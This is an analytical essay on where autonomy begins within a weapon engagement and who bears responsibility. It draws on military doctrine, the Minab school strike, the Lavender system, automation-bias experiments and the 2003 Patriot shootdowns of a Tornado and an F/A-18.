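# Where Autonomy Begins Within a Single Weapon Engagement, and Who Answers for the Result

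## The stages of an engagement

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets by itself once a person has activated it. Weapons had part of this ability by May 1943, when the American Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo, first saw combat. It used hydrophones to detect German submarines and steered itself towards their noise. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, traces the development of these weapons from Fido to air defences that can carry out a whole attack on their own. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under a United Nations treaty on conventional arms, and in 2019 they agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use force.

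That agreement does not specify which decisions, and an attack contains several. A machine can take over some of them while a person keeps the others. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) offer tests that place the start of autonomy at different points. Ordinary offices now face a milder form of this problem with AI agents, which are programs that carry out computer tasks step by step and need rules about which steps they may run without a person's approval.

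### Four stages

An engagement is one use of force against one target or group of targets, from the search to the weapon's effect. CNAS describes it as a sequence of actions that ends with an attack, which soldiers also call a kill chain. It lists the jobs that machines have taken over: acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to operators, ranking them, timing the shot, and homing in at the end. All of these fit into four stages: search, identification, commitment and terminal guidance. Suppose an air force wants to destroy a truck-mounted air-defence radar parked near a public road.

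Search starts with an area, a period of time and some idea of what to look for. The searcher, human or machine, decides where to point the sensors and which returns to examine further. The result is a detection, such as a truck-sized object, not yet identified, two hundred metres from the road.

Identification determines what the detected object is. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, separates three levels: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of platform it is, and, where possible, what it intends to do. The result is a description that someone can act on, such as "hostile air-defence radar, at these coordinates". Much of the accidental killing in war starts at this stage. CNAS cites an analysis of combat in Afghanistan which found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused, and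 that human operators made most of those mistakes.

Commitment is the decision to strike the target. It depends on the identification and on everything else that bears on whether to strike, including the rules of engagement (standing orders on when troops may use force), the traffic on the road, the value of the radar, and the other ways of dealing with it. The decision results in an order or a weapon release, after which the strike goes ahead unless someone or something stops it. Identification and commitment are separate stages, though a confident identification often leads straight to a decision to strike. A correctly identified radar may still be a target to leave alone, for instance while a bus is unloading beside it.

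Terminal guidance is the last phase of flight, in which the munition's own sensors steer it onto the target. It needs a picture from the seeker (the sensor in the nose) and some record of what to steer towards. The munition makes small course corrections until it hits one particular point. If only one object is in view, there is no choice of target left to make. If several are in view, the seeker has to fix on one of them, and steering begins to closely resemble choosing a target.

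Activation is the human act that puts the weapon into a state in which it can proceed by itself. It can come before the search or after the commitment, so it is not a fifth stage. CNAS treats this order as the visible difference between two families of weapon. In the first, a person chooses the target and then activates the weapon. In the second, a person activates the weapon, which then selects the target.

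### How the stages fit military doctrine

The US military has its own list of stages: "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". It grew out of a remark by General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force Chief of Staff, who predicted in October 1996 that it would become possible to find, track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. The prediction became an unofficial Air Force slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

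In the U.S. Air Force version, the find step yields a potential target. The fix step confirms what and where it is, and the track step keeps sensors on it and refines the identification. In the target step, staff check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement, the law of war and the likely harm to civilians. They also choose a suitable weapon and obtain approval. In the engage step, they confirm again that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator. The assess step is a review of the result.

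"Find" corresponds to search, and "fix" and "track" together make up identification. Commitment spans two steps, with the approval in "target" and the order in "engage". Terminal guidance is part of "engage" and has no step of its own. That is natural enough in a manual for operations centre staff, whose main work is over when the order reaches the operator, but it leaves the doctrine without a separate word for the part of the attack that machines took over first.

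The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the joint targeting cycle into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, mission planning and execution, and assessment. All six steps of the engagement, from find to assess, take place within the fifth phase. If planners already had the target on an approved list, these steps usually only confirm earlier decisions, though they occasionally change or cancel them. A commander may therefore have approved the strike on the radar well before any aircraft looks for it.

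The Pentagon approved a revision of the 2018 text in April 2026 but did not publish it. Amoussou (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, writes that a human operator starts each action under the existing procedure, while under the new text AI would start some of the steps under a human supervisor. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. These statements can both be true, since AI could start a search without committing to a strike.

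The observe-orient-decide-act loop of US Air Force colonel John Boyd corresponds more loosely to these stages. It still appears in reporting on the speed of AI in war, such as a CNN article carried by KTVZ. Observing resembles search, orienting resembles identification, deciding is commitment, and acting covers the launch and everything after it. But the loop describes how a combatant thinks, and a pilot may repeat it a dozen times within one stage, so it is a poor tool for identifying which part of an attack a machine performed.

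In all of these schemes, a stage is a function, a piece of work that somebody or something has to do, and it need not happen at a separate time. The U.S. Air Force notes that find and fix can happen almost simultaneously when the aircraft that detects a target is also the one that may attack it. If the sensors lose the target, the crew may have to fix it again, or even find it again. The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise allow the steps to run in parallel and to repeat. In a fast automatic defence, all four stages can pass faster than an onlooker could name one of them, but each still happens, and it makes sense to ask who did it.

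### In, on and out of the loop

Most public argument about these weapons uses a different vocabulary. In CNAS's terms, a person is "in the loop" when the system performs a task and then waits for the person to act before continuing. A person is "on the loop" when the system can sense, decide and act by itself while the person watches and can abort. "Out of the loop" means the system proceeds with no further human intervention. Writers differ on what "the loop" itself means. DiNapoli (2026) points out in *The End of the Loop* that one much-cited law article uses it simply as another name for an algorithmic decision-making process.

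The labels are clear enough when applied to a task, but they cause trouble when people apply them to whole weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, assigns one label to each class: semi-autonomous weapons are "in the loop", human-supervised ones "on the loop", and autonomous ones "out of the loop". Under this scheme, a fire-and-forget missile counts as an in-the-loop weapon, although it steers itself to the target after launch. The pilot who fires it is in the loop at commitment and out of it at terminal guidance, so a single label for the missile leaves out one of those facts.

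The same hardware can also be labelled differently at different times. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview its chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack, which would put the operator in the loop, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* observes. Some writers also use the terms loosely. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* says that commanders remain the "final arbiters of lethal force" but calls this arrangement "human-on-the-loop", where most people would say "in".

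Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggests giving up the "loop" language for these weapons. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09 in 2023, and reports that the directive deliberately omits the phrase "human in the loop". Horowitz objects that there are two loops, an operational one in which a commander authorises a mission and the use of force, and a tactical one in which somebody handles a particular shot. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships from missiles, normally works under direct human control, but an operator facing more threats than a person can track may switch it to an automatic mode. A person has then judged that the ship needs defending and that it is time for automatic fire, but no person picks the individual missile to shoot at.

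Horowitz prefers to say that a human is always responsible for the use of force. That may be right as policy, but it is equally true of a rifle shot, a cruise missile and an armed drone searching for targets on its own, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The official phrases that avoid the word "loop" have the same weakness. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes two of them, the American "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and the British "appropriate human oversight", and neither specifies a stage of the engagement.

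The labels become useful again when applied to individual stages, and official thinking already tends towards this approach. A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, says that the appropriate level of human judgment can differ "even across different functions in a weapon system". INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the US National Defense University, proposes command arrangements that give more latitude to software that classifies sensor data and require immediate human approval for designating and engaging a target.

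### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Keeping a human in the loop is appealing partly because it seems to guarantee that someone can be held to account. DiNapoli cites an IBM explainer on AI safety for the claim that such approaches "help ensure that an actual person is accountable". They may well do so, but accountable is only one of three things a person can be after a strike goes wrong.

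To be responsible, in the ethical sense, is to deserve blame. To be accountable is to have to answer to someone who can demand an explanation, such as a superior officer, an inquiry or a parliament. To be liable is to be open to a legal penalty or an order to pay. All three often apply to the same person, which is why everyday speech hardly separates them, but any one can apply without the other two. An officer on duty during a bad strike may have to explain it to an inquiry and be cleared of blame. The state may owe money to the victim's family although no individual did anything wrong. An engineer who knew of a fault in the seeker and kept quiet may deserve blame even if no inquiry or court ever assigns it.

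Horowitz writes that a commander who sends autonomous aircraft on a mission would be "accountable and responsible" for the force they use. A military can make anyone accountable by writing it into the chain of command. Whether the commander is also responsible, in the sense of deserving blame for what the aircraft did, depends on what they knew and could control. Some philosophers think that sometimes nobody will deserve blame, which they call a responsibility gap.

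### One strike, four variants

The radar in the earlier example stands by a road with two support vehicles (a generator truck and a command truck), and ordinary traffic passes close by. In every variant of the example, the munition destroys a delivery lorry and kills the driver, which nobody wanted. The variants differ in who did what beforehand.

In variant A, analysts search drone video, find the radar and identify it correctly. An officer commits to the strike and a crew launches a homing missile. In the last seconds, the lorry drives past the radar and the missile's seeker shifts onto the lorry. Homing missiles are widespread, and heat-seeking air-to-air versions were first used in combat in 1958.

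In variant B, software searches the sensor feeds, marks the lorry as the radar and presents it to an officer, who approves the strike. The munition then flies where the officer sent it. SAGE, the American air-defence network of the late 1950s, worked in a similar way. It turned radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences could intercept the aircraft, and the operators then gave the order. Modern software does far more of the sorting. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that when a system ranks and filters the options before a person sees them, it has already partly shaped the decision, even though the person keeps the authority to make it.

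In variant C, people find and identify the radar and its two support vehicles, and an officer names those three vehicles as a group to attack, leaving the munition to pick one when it arrives. By then the lorry has pulled in among them, and the munition picks the lorry instead. The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, works in roughly this way on a larger scale. It releases 40 submunitions over a group of targets, and each can select and attack an armoured vehicle by itself, across an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet.

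In variant D, a person activates a munition over an area, with a stored description of the radar truck and a time limit. The truck has driven off. The munition searches for it, finds it, matches it to the description and attacks. The Israeli Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, could already detect and destroy radars without an operator choosing them. The American LOCAAS was even closer to variant D. It was designed to fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles for missile launchers (more if the area was closer) and destroy whatever matched its library of targets. It tested well. According to CNAS, the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially in wider or longer searches.

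| Variant | Search | Identification | Commitment | Terminal guidance | When a person activates the munition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | People | People | Person | Munition | After committing to the radar |
| B | Software | Software | Person, by approving | Munition | After approving the proposed target |
| C | People | People for the group, munition for the vehicle | Person for the group, munition for the vehicle | Munition | After naming the group |
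| D | Munition | Munition | Munition, within the area and time a person set | Munition | Before anyone or anything has found a target |

Delegation to machines can skip a stage and resume after it. In variant B, machines do the search and the identification, a person makes the commitment, and a machine takes over again for the final approach. The table's variants, from A to D, are therefore not a sequence in which each one hands one more stage to the machine.

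Counting the delegated stages doesn't work either. Variant B leaves three of the four stages entirely to machines, but a person chose the object that the munition struck. Variant C leaves only one stage entirely to the machine, but no person chose the lorry or any other individual vehicle.

The allocation can change during an attack. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks. The tanks scatter to seek cover before the drones arrive. If the swarm then looks for them one by one, an engagement that began as variant C now includes a machine search and is moving toward variant D, though no one has given a new order.

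## Search and identification by machine

In variant B, an officer approved a strike on a lorry that software had marked as a radar. Software that finds, ranks or proposes targets but leaves the decision to a person is called a decision-support system. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* lists these systems separately from autonomous weapons and warns that people may rely on them too heavily.

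A prominent example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It combines satellite imagery, radar, reports from human sources and other data. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, and that the system can suggest targets and help rank the ways of hitting them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that twenty people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the Iraq war.

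Much of a large targeting staff's work never reaches the officer who decides. Analysts choose where to look next, which shapes to examine again, what to call them and which ones to drop. Software that replaces the analysts takes over all of these choices. Decisions to drop a shape are the hardest to supervise, because the officer can reject only what the software proposes.

### What a label settles

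Identification involves several judgements that are easy to confuse. It starts from a detection, which establishes only that something is there. Classification gives the object a type, such as air-defence radar, delivery lorry or bus. Recognition picks out one specific object, such as the truck that tracked an aircraft yesterday or a building on an existing target list. Lawful status is whether the laws of war permit an attack on the object now.

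Sensors can supply evidence for all of these, but a target's legal status also depends on things no sensor measures. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* sets out the rules in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". If there is doubt about an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, the attacker must presume it is still civilian. Those who plan an attack must also do everything feasible to verify the target. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the definition of a military objective and the duty to verify count as customary law.

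How much a type label helps in deciding whether a target may be attacked depends on the object. "Battle tank" is nearly enough, unless the crew is climbing out with its hands up, but "pickup truck" or "two-storey building" is almost no help. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger's argument against handing lethal decisions to machines, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Software could label the child correctly every time without determining what the child is doing.

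A strike in Syria in 2019 shows how few steps can separate detection from attack. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of the American surveillance was pointed at the compound. Image-recognition software from Project Maven, the programme behind today's system, detected a vehicle about three hundred metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who later said that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). On this account, the software detected the vehicle, but somebody else, or nobody in particular, decided that a vehicle near the raid was an enemy.

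### Why half the proposals can be wrong

Even software that classifies well can produce a list with many mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles pass through an area in a day and 20 of them are valid targets. The software flags 95% of the valid targets and only 2% of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 19 valid targets and about 20 other vehicles, so about half of the proposals the officer receives are wrong.

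This can look like a trick, because the same software handles about 98% of the vehicles correctly, and its maker could honestly advertise that number. But nearly all of those correct answers concern ordinary traffic that the officer never sees. The officer needs to know how likely a vehicle is to be valid, given that the software flagged it. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(valid | flagged) = P(flagged | valid) × P(valid) ÷ [P(flagged | valid) × P(valid) + P(flagged | invalid) × P(invalid)]

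With the figures above, that is 0.95 × 0.02 ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98), or about 0.49.

P(valid) is the base rate, the share of valid targets among everything the software examines. It describes the area, and no improvement to the software changes it. Here is the same software in four different places:

| Valid targets per 1,000 vehicles | Valid vehicles flagged | Invalid vehicles flagged | Share of proposals that are right |
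|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| 20 | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 20 | 9% |

The top row could represent a test range where engineers have parked equal numbers of targets and decoys, and the bottom row a city. A system that did very well on the range could be wrong nine times out of ten in the city without malfunctioning.

One remedy is a stricter setting. Suppose the software flags 80% of the valid vehicles and 0.5% of the others. In the original example, the officer would get 16 valid proposals and about 5 invalid ones, and the software would miss four valid vehicles. Whoever picks the setting decides, before any officer looks at a screen, how many invalid proposals to accept for each target found.

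The other remedy is a human check. A reviewer who catches nine out of ten wrong proposals and passes nearly all the right ones would reduce the original list to about 18 valid targets and 2 mistakes. But this estimate assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the software's. If both work from the same blurred frame, a lorry that fooled the software will probably fool the reviewer too.

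### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite imagery described by Just Security shows that it was separate from the base by 2016, with its own fence, three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which ran the American campaign, reportedly drew up coordinates from that listing without checking it against recent images.

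A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible. President Trump blamed Iran, and by June the United States had not officially admitted causing the deaths.

The building at those coordinates was the one in the file, so detection, classification and recognition did not fail here as they had with the lorry. The building's use had changed, and its lawful status with it, so a sharper seeker on the missile would have made no difference.

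Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the error. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused it and that ordinary human error was more likely. Albergotti's sources also blamed the analysts who had built the target list over decades and missed both the new walls and the public information about a school. They thought AI would have been less likely to make this mistake. Image-comparison software could have spotted the changes, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a review.

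A different account followed in September. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that the site had been entered into Maven with other candidates and had emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, relays their claim that some staff relied too heavily on the software. These users expected it to flag outdated records and contradictions, though it is not clear why. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. After the strike, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target.

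These accounts can be reconciled. People created the wrong label and left it in the database, and Maven passed it along, perhaps making it look as if it had been checked. Palantir's denial could also be true, because software can meet its contract's requirements while its users stop doing a check that they assume it performs.

CNN's reporting from July is harder to fit in. According to The New Arab's summary, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency". If that platform was Maven, the users who expected it to give warnings were right, and somebody overrode the warnings. The failure would then be haste, which is nearly the opposite of relying too much on a machine.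 If it was a separate system, both haste and overreliance may have occurred.

Other safeguards had weakened. Torpey reports that one analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm team reviewed the site. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time for extra confirmation. The underlying weakness is not new. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common.

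A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon opened its own investigation in March but delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. It had not released its findings by 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The stale record is therefore well supported, but the claim that staff trusted Maven too much rests on anonymous officials describing a report the public cannot read.

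Software can also introduce a false identification. Torpey mentions a special operations analyst whose chatbot invented the claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, is more worried about mistakes people already make. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error".

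### Lavender

The Israeli army's Lavender system deals with people, whose status as lawful targets is harder to establish than a radar's. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. It also reported that officers often spent about twenty seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army replied that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

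Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, think the account of decisions made in seconds was probably incorrect. In their reading, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, whoever set the threshold made the important choice, rather than the officer at the screen, because the threshold determines how many wrong names get through.

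Both sides accept that the system exists and that analysts used it when looking for targets. They disagree about whether it proposed people as targets or only organised what the army already knew about them. That distinction may matter less than the army implies in its reply, since at Minab an ordinary database entry was enough to put a school on a target list.

### Mistakes without a machine

People can misidentify targets without any machine involved. Ramos describes leading a Ranger platoon in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, but they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were among the wounded, and one of them nearly lost his eyesight.

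Three sources had agreed, but their agreement may have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because tired soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are likely to think they see the enemy. The same problem of independence arises with the reviewer and the blurred frame. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the sources might have changed the outcome, but opposes any system that would make the decision itself.

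In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes mistook the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacker and shot it down, killing 290 people. O'Connor describes this as human error by an overwhelmed crew, with little or no AI involved. But the ship had an automated combat system, Aegis, and Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification. A rule telling people to distrust the machine would not have helped.

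### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion more readily than its reliability justifies. It takes the form of errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's suggestions even when they are good.

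Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for errors of commission, in a survey run in 2022 and published in 2024. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the features hidden. They gave an answer, then usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described this source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Recommendations were right or wrong at random.

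People switched more often when the instructions described the adviser as thoroughly tested. People who knew a little about AI also seemed more prone to automation bias than people who knew a lot. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, the overconfidence of people who have learned a little about a subject.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. In rounds where a careful look could settle the answer, the public group switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The totals behind those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. In the study's statistical model, the rates for trials with wrong advice are about 18% for the public group and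 8% for the cadets.

The cadets also rightly gave weight to testing, switching nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI hardly mattered. Training may explain this, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. A gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores.

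The study's other main figure is less reliable. Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues take to mean that aversion is far more common than bias. However, the number of trials they count is about what the design would produce for all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45% probably includes many people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had nothing to change.

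Results from other fields suggest that automation bias depends heavily on the setting. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. The four without it all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. The bias was much weaker in studies that found it under similarly realistic conditions. Many of the strongest results came from paid online workers judging matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

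That is somewhat encouraging for professional targeting staff. But Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. People who use a reliable system learn to see checking as a waste of time. The aircraft experiments also did not test errors of omission, the type of mistake alleged at Minab, where staff reportedly took the absence of an alert as a sign that the record was sound.

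### Has the approver identified the target?

Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). At the identification stage, an officer who approves a machine's label may not have identified the target at all.

Armies have always let officers act on identifications made by other people. A platoon leader who accepts a sniper's report adopts it, and one could say the same of an officer who accepts a label from software. But the platoon leader can ask the sniper what exactly was moving and how good the view was, and the sniper can mention unprompted that something looks odd. Most targeting software provides only the information its designers planned for. A language model can respond to almost any question, but its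 explanation may be fluent without matching how the label was produced.

A reasonable test is whether the approver would probably have noticed a wrong label. To catch and act on such an error, the approver needs evidence besides the label, the skill to read it, and enough time and freedom to say no. An officer who studies a current image and finds the radar's antenna in it has identified the radar, even though software found the truck first. But if the officer approves the strike after seeing only a red marker and coordinates, they are relying on an identification made by someone or something else.

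By this test, participants in the aircraft experiments did identify the aircraft, because they had to give their own answer before they saw the machine's. In variant B the officer sees the label first and looks at the lorry already expecting a radar. The experiments may therefore understate how often such an officer would accept a mistaken label. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the software's would be an easy precaution, though it would use some of the time the software saves.

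On the public evidence, only analysts working years before the Minab strike identified the school building in this sense, and they may well have been right at the time. Everyone afterwards, including those who approved the strike, relied on that identification, and Maven did not make a new one.

Approval is even less of a check on the search. In the invented example, an officer could carefully examine all 39 proposals and reject every wrong one. The proposals still wouldn't show the officer the radar that the software missed, or a bus parked beside a valid target if the software had no instruction to show buses.

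## Commitment as a human decision

An officer who relies on someone else's identification may still be the one who decides to strike. A person can commit to a strike by ordering it, approving a proposal, letting the time for a veto run out, or activating a system that will commit later. These can look alike on a console, since each may require only one button press or none.

| Form of commitment | What the person knows | Alternatives | Would refusal stop the strike? | If the person does nothing |
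|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a strike | Whatever they and their staff have found out | Wait, look again, use another weapon, leave the target alone | Yes, unless a superior insists | No strike |
| Approving a proposal | What the proposal shows, plus anything they look up | Yes or no, sometimes "look again" | Yes, if nobody else can approve it | No strike |
| Not vetoing | The same, within a time limit | Stop it or let it go | Yes, if it comes in time | Strike |
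| Activating a system | A type of target, an area and a period | Many before activation, few afterwards | Yes before activation, afterwards only with a link to the weapon | No strike before activation, perhaps one afterwards |

Approval and veto can give the officer the same information and the same two choices. But if the officer is distracted or undecided, the strike waits under approval and goes ahead under a veto.

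Neither veto nor activation is new. Besides Phalanx and Harpy-type drones, *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American policy group ARI, lists the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot among the weapons that can, under defined conditions, engage without a human pulling the trigger for each shot.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot, a ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes the shot. In both modes the operator can abort the interceptor in flight. Raytheon, the manufacturer, has described the system as having "automated operations" with a "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The override is a veto, even though Raytheon calls it "man-in-the-loop".

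Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of the system's automatic mode to a very different weapon, Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where commanders would have tolerated a high risk of error. The Army originally told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to manage each step of an interception.

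Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The crew of a Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The battery's computer tracked the Tornado and displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. They launched a missile, which killed both airmen aboard the Tornado.

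The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises, found weaknesses in nearly every check that might have saved them:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the crew no warning.
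- The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit.

The inquiry called this last condition "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely alone, not that the machine was autonomous. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

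The Ministry of Defence does not give the battery's engagement mode, but it writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests approval. Hawley's account implies that units were using automatic mode at the time, in which case the crew failed to veto the launch. Refusal would have stopped the shot in either mode, but the crew had very little reason to refuse. The symbol, the course and the lack of an IFF reply all pointed to a missile, and if it was one, waiting might have killed them. Their rules of engagement already allowed them to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, so once they accepted the label, they had almost nothing left to decide. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence.

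Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. The order to return a launcher to ready sounded like a preparation but was, in effect, the decision to fire.

Ten days after the Tornado, on 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, its seeker searched for a target and detected a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

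The human commitment came with the order to ready the launchers, but the person who gave it did not think he was committing to anything. The software had committed to intercepting a missile that did not exist, and the interceptor's seeker then found a real jet, which nobody had decided to shoot at. The only human choice left was to abort the interceptor in flight, and Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged the jet.

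Official findings placed more blame on the soldiers. US Central Command concluded that two batteries had misidentified the jet and that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, though NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* notes that the published summary gave no details. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. A crew can break a written procedure while following its training, so both accounts may be right. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, uses the F/A-18 case as an example of fallible human judgement.

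Patriot's error rate was tiny per coalition sortie but alarming per engagement. The Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005) counts about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in the 30 days of the campaign. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft by mistake, which is about one in 20,000 sorties but two of only eleven engagements. This is the base-rate problem again, with thousands of friendly flights for every hostile missile.

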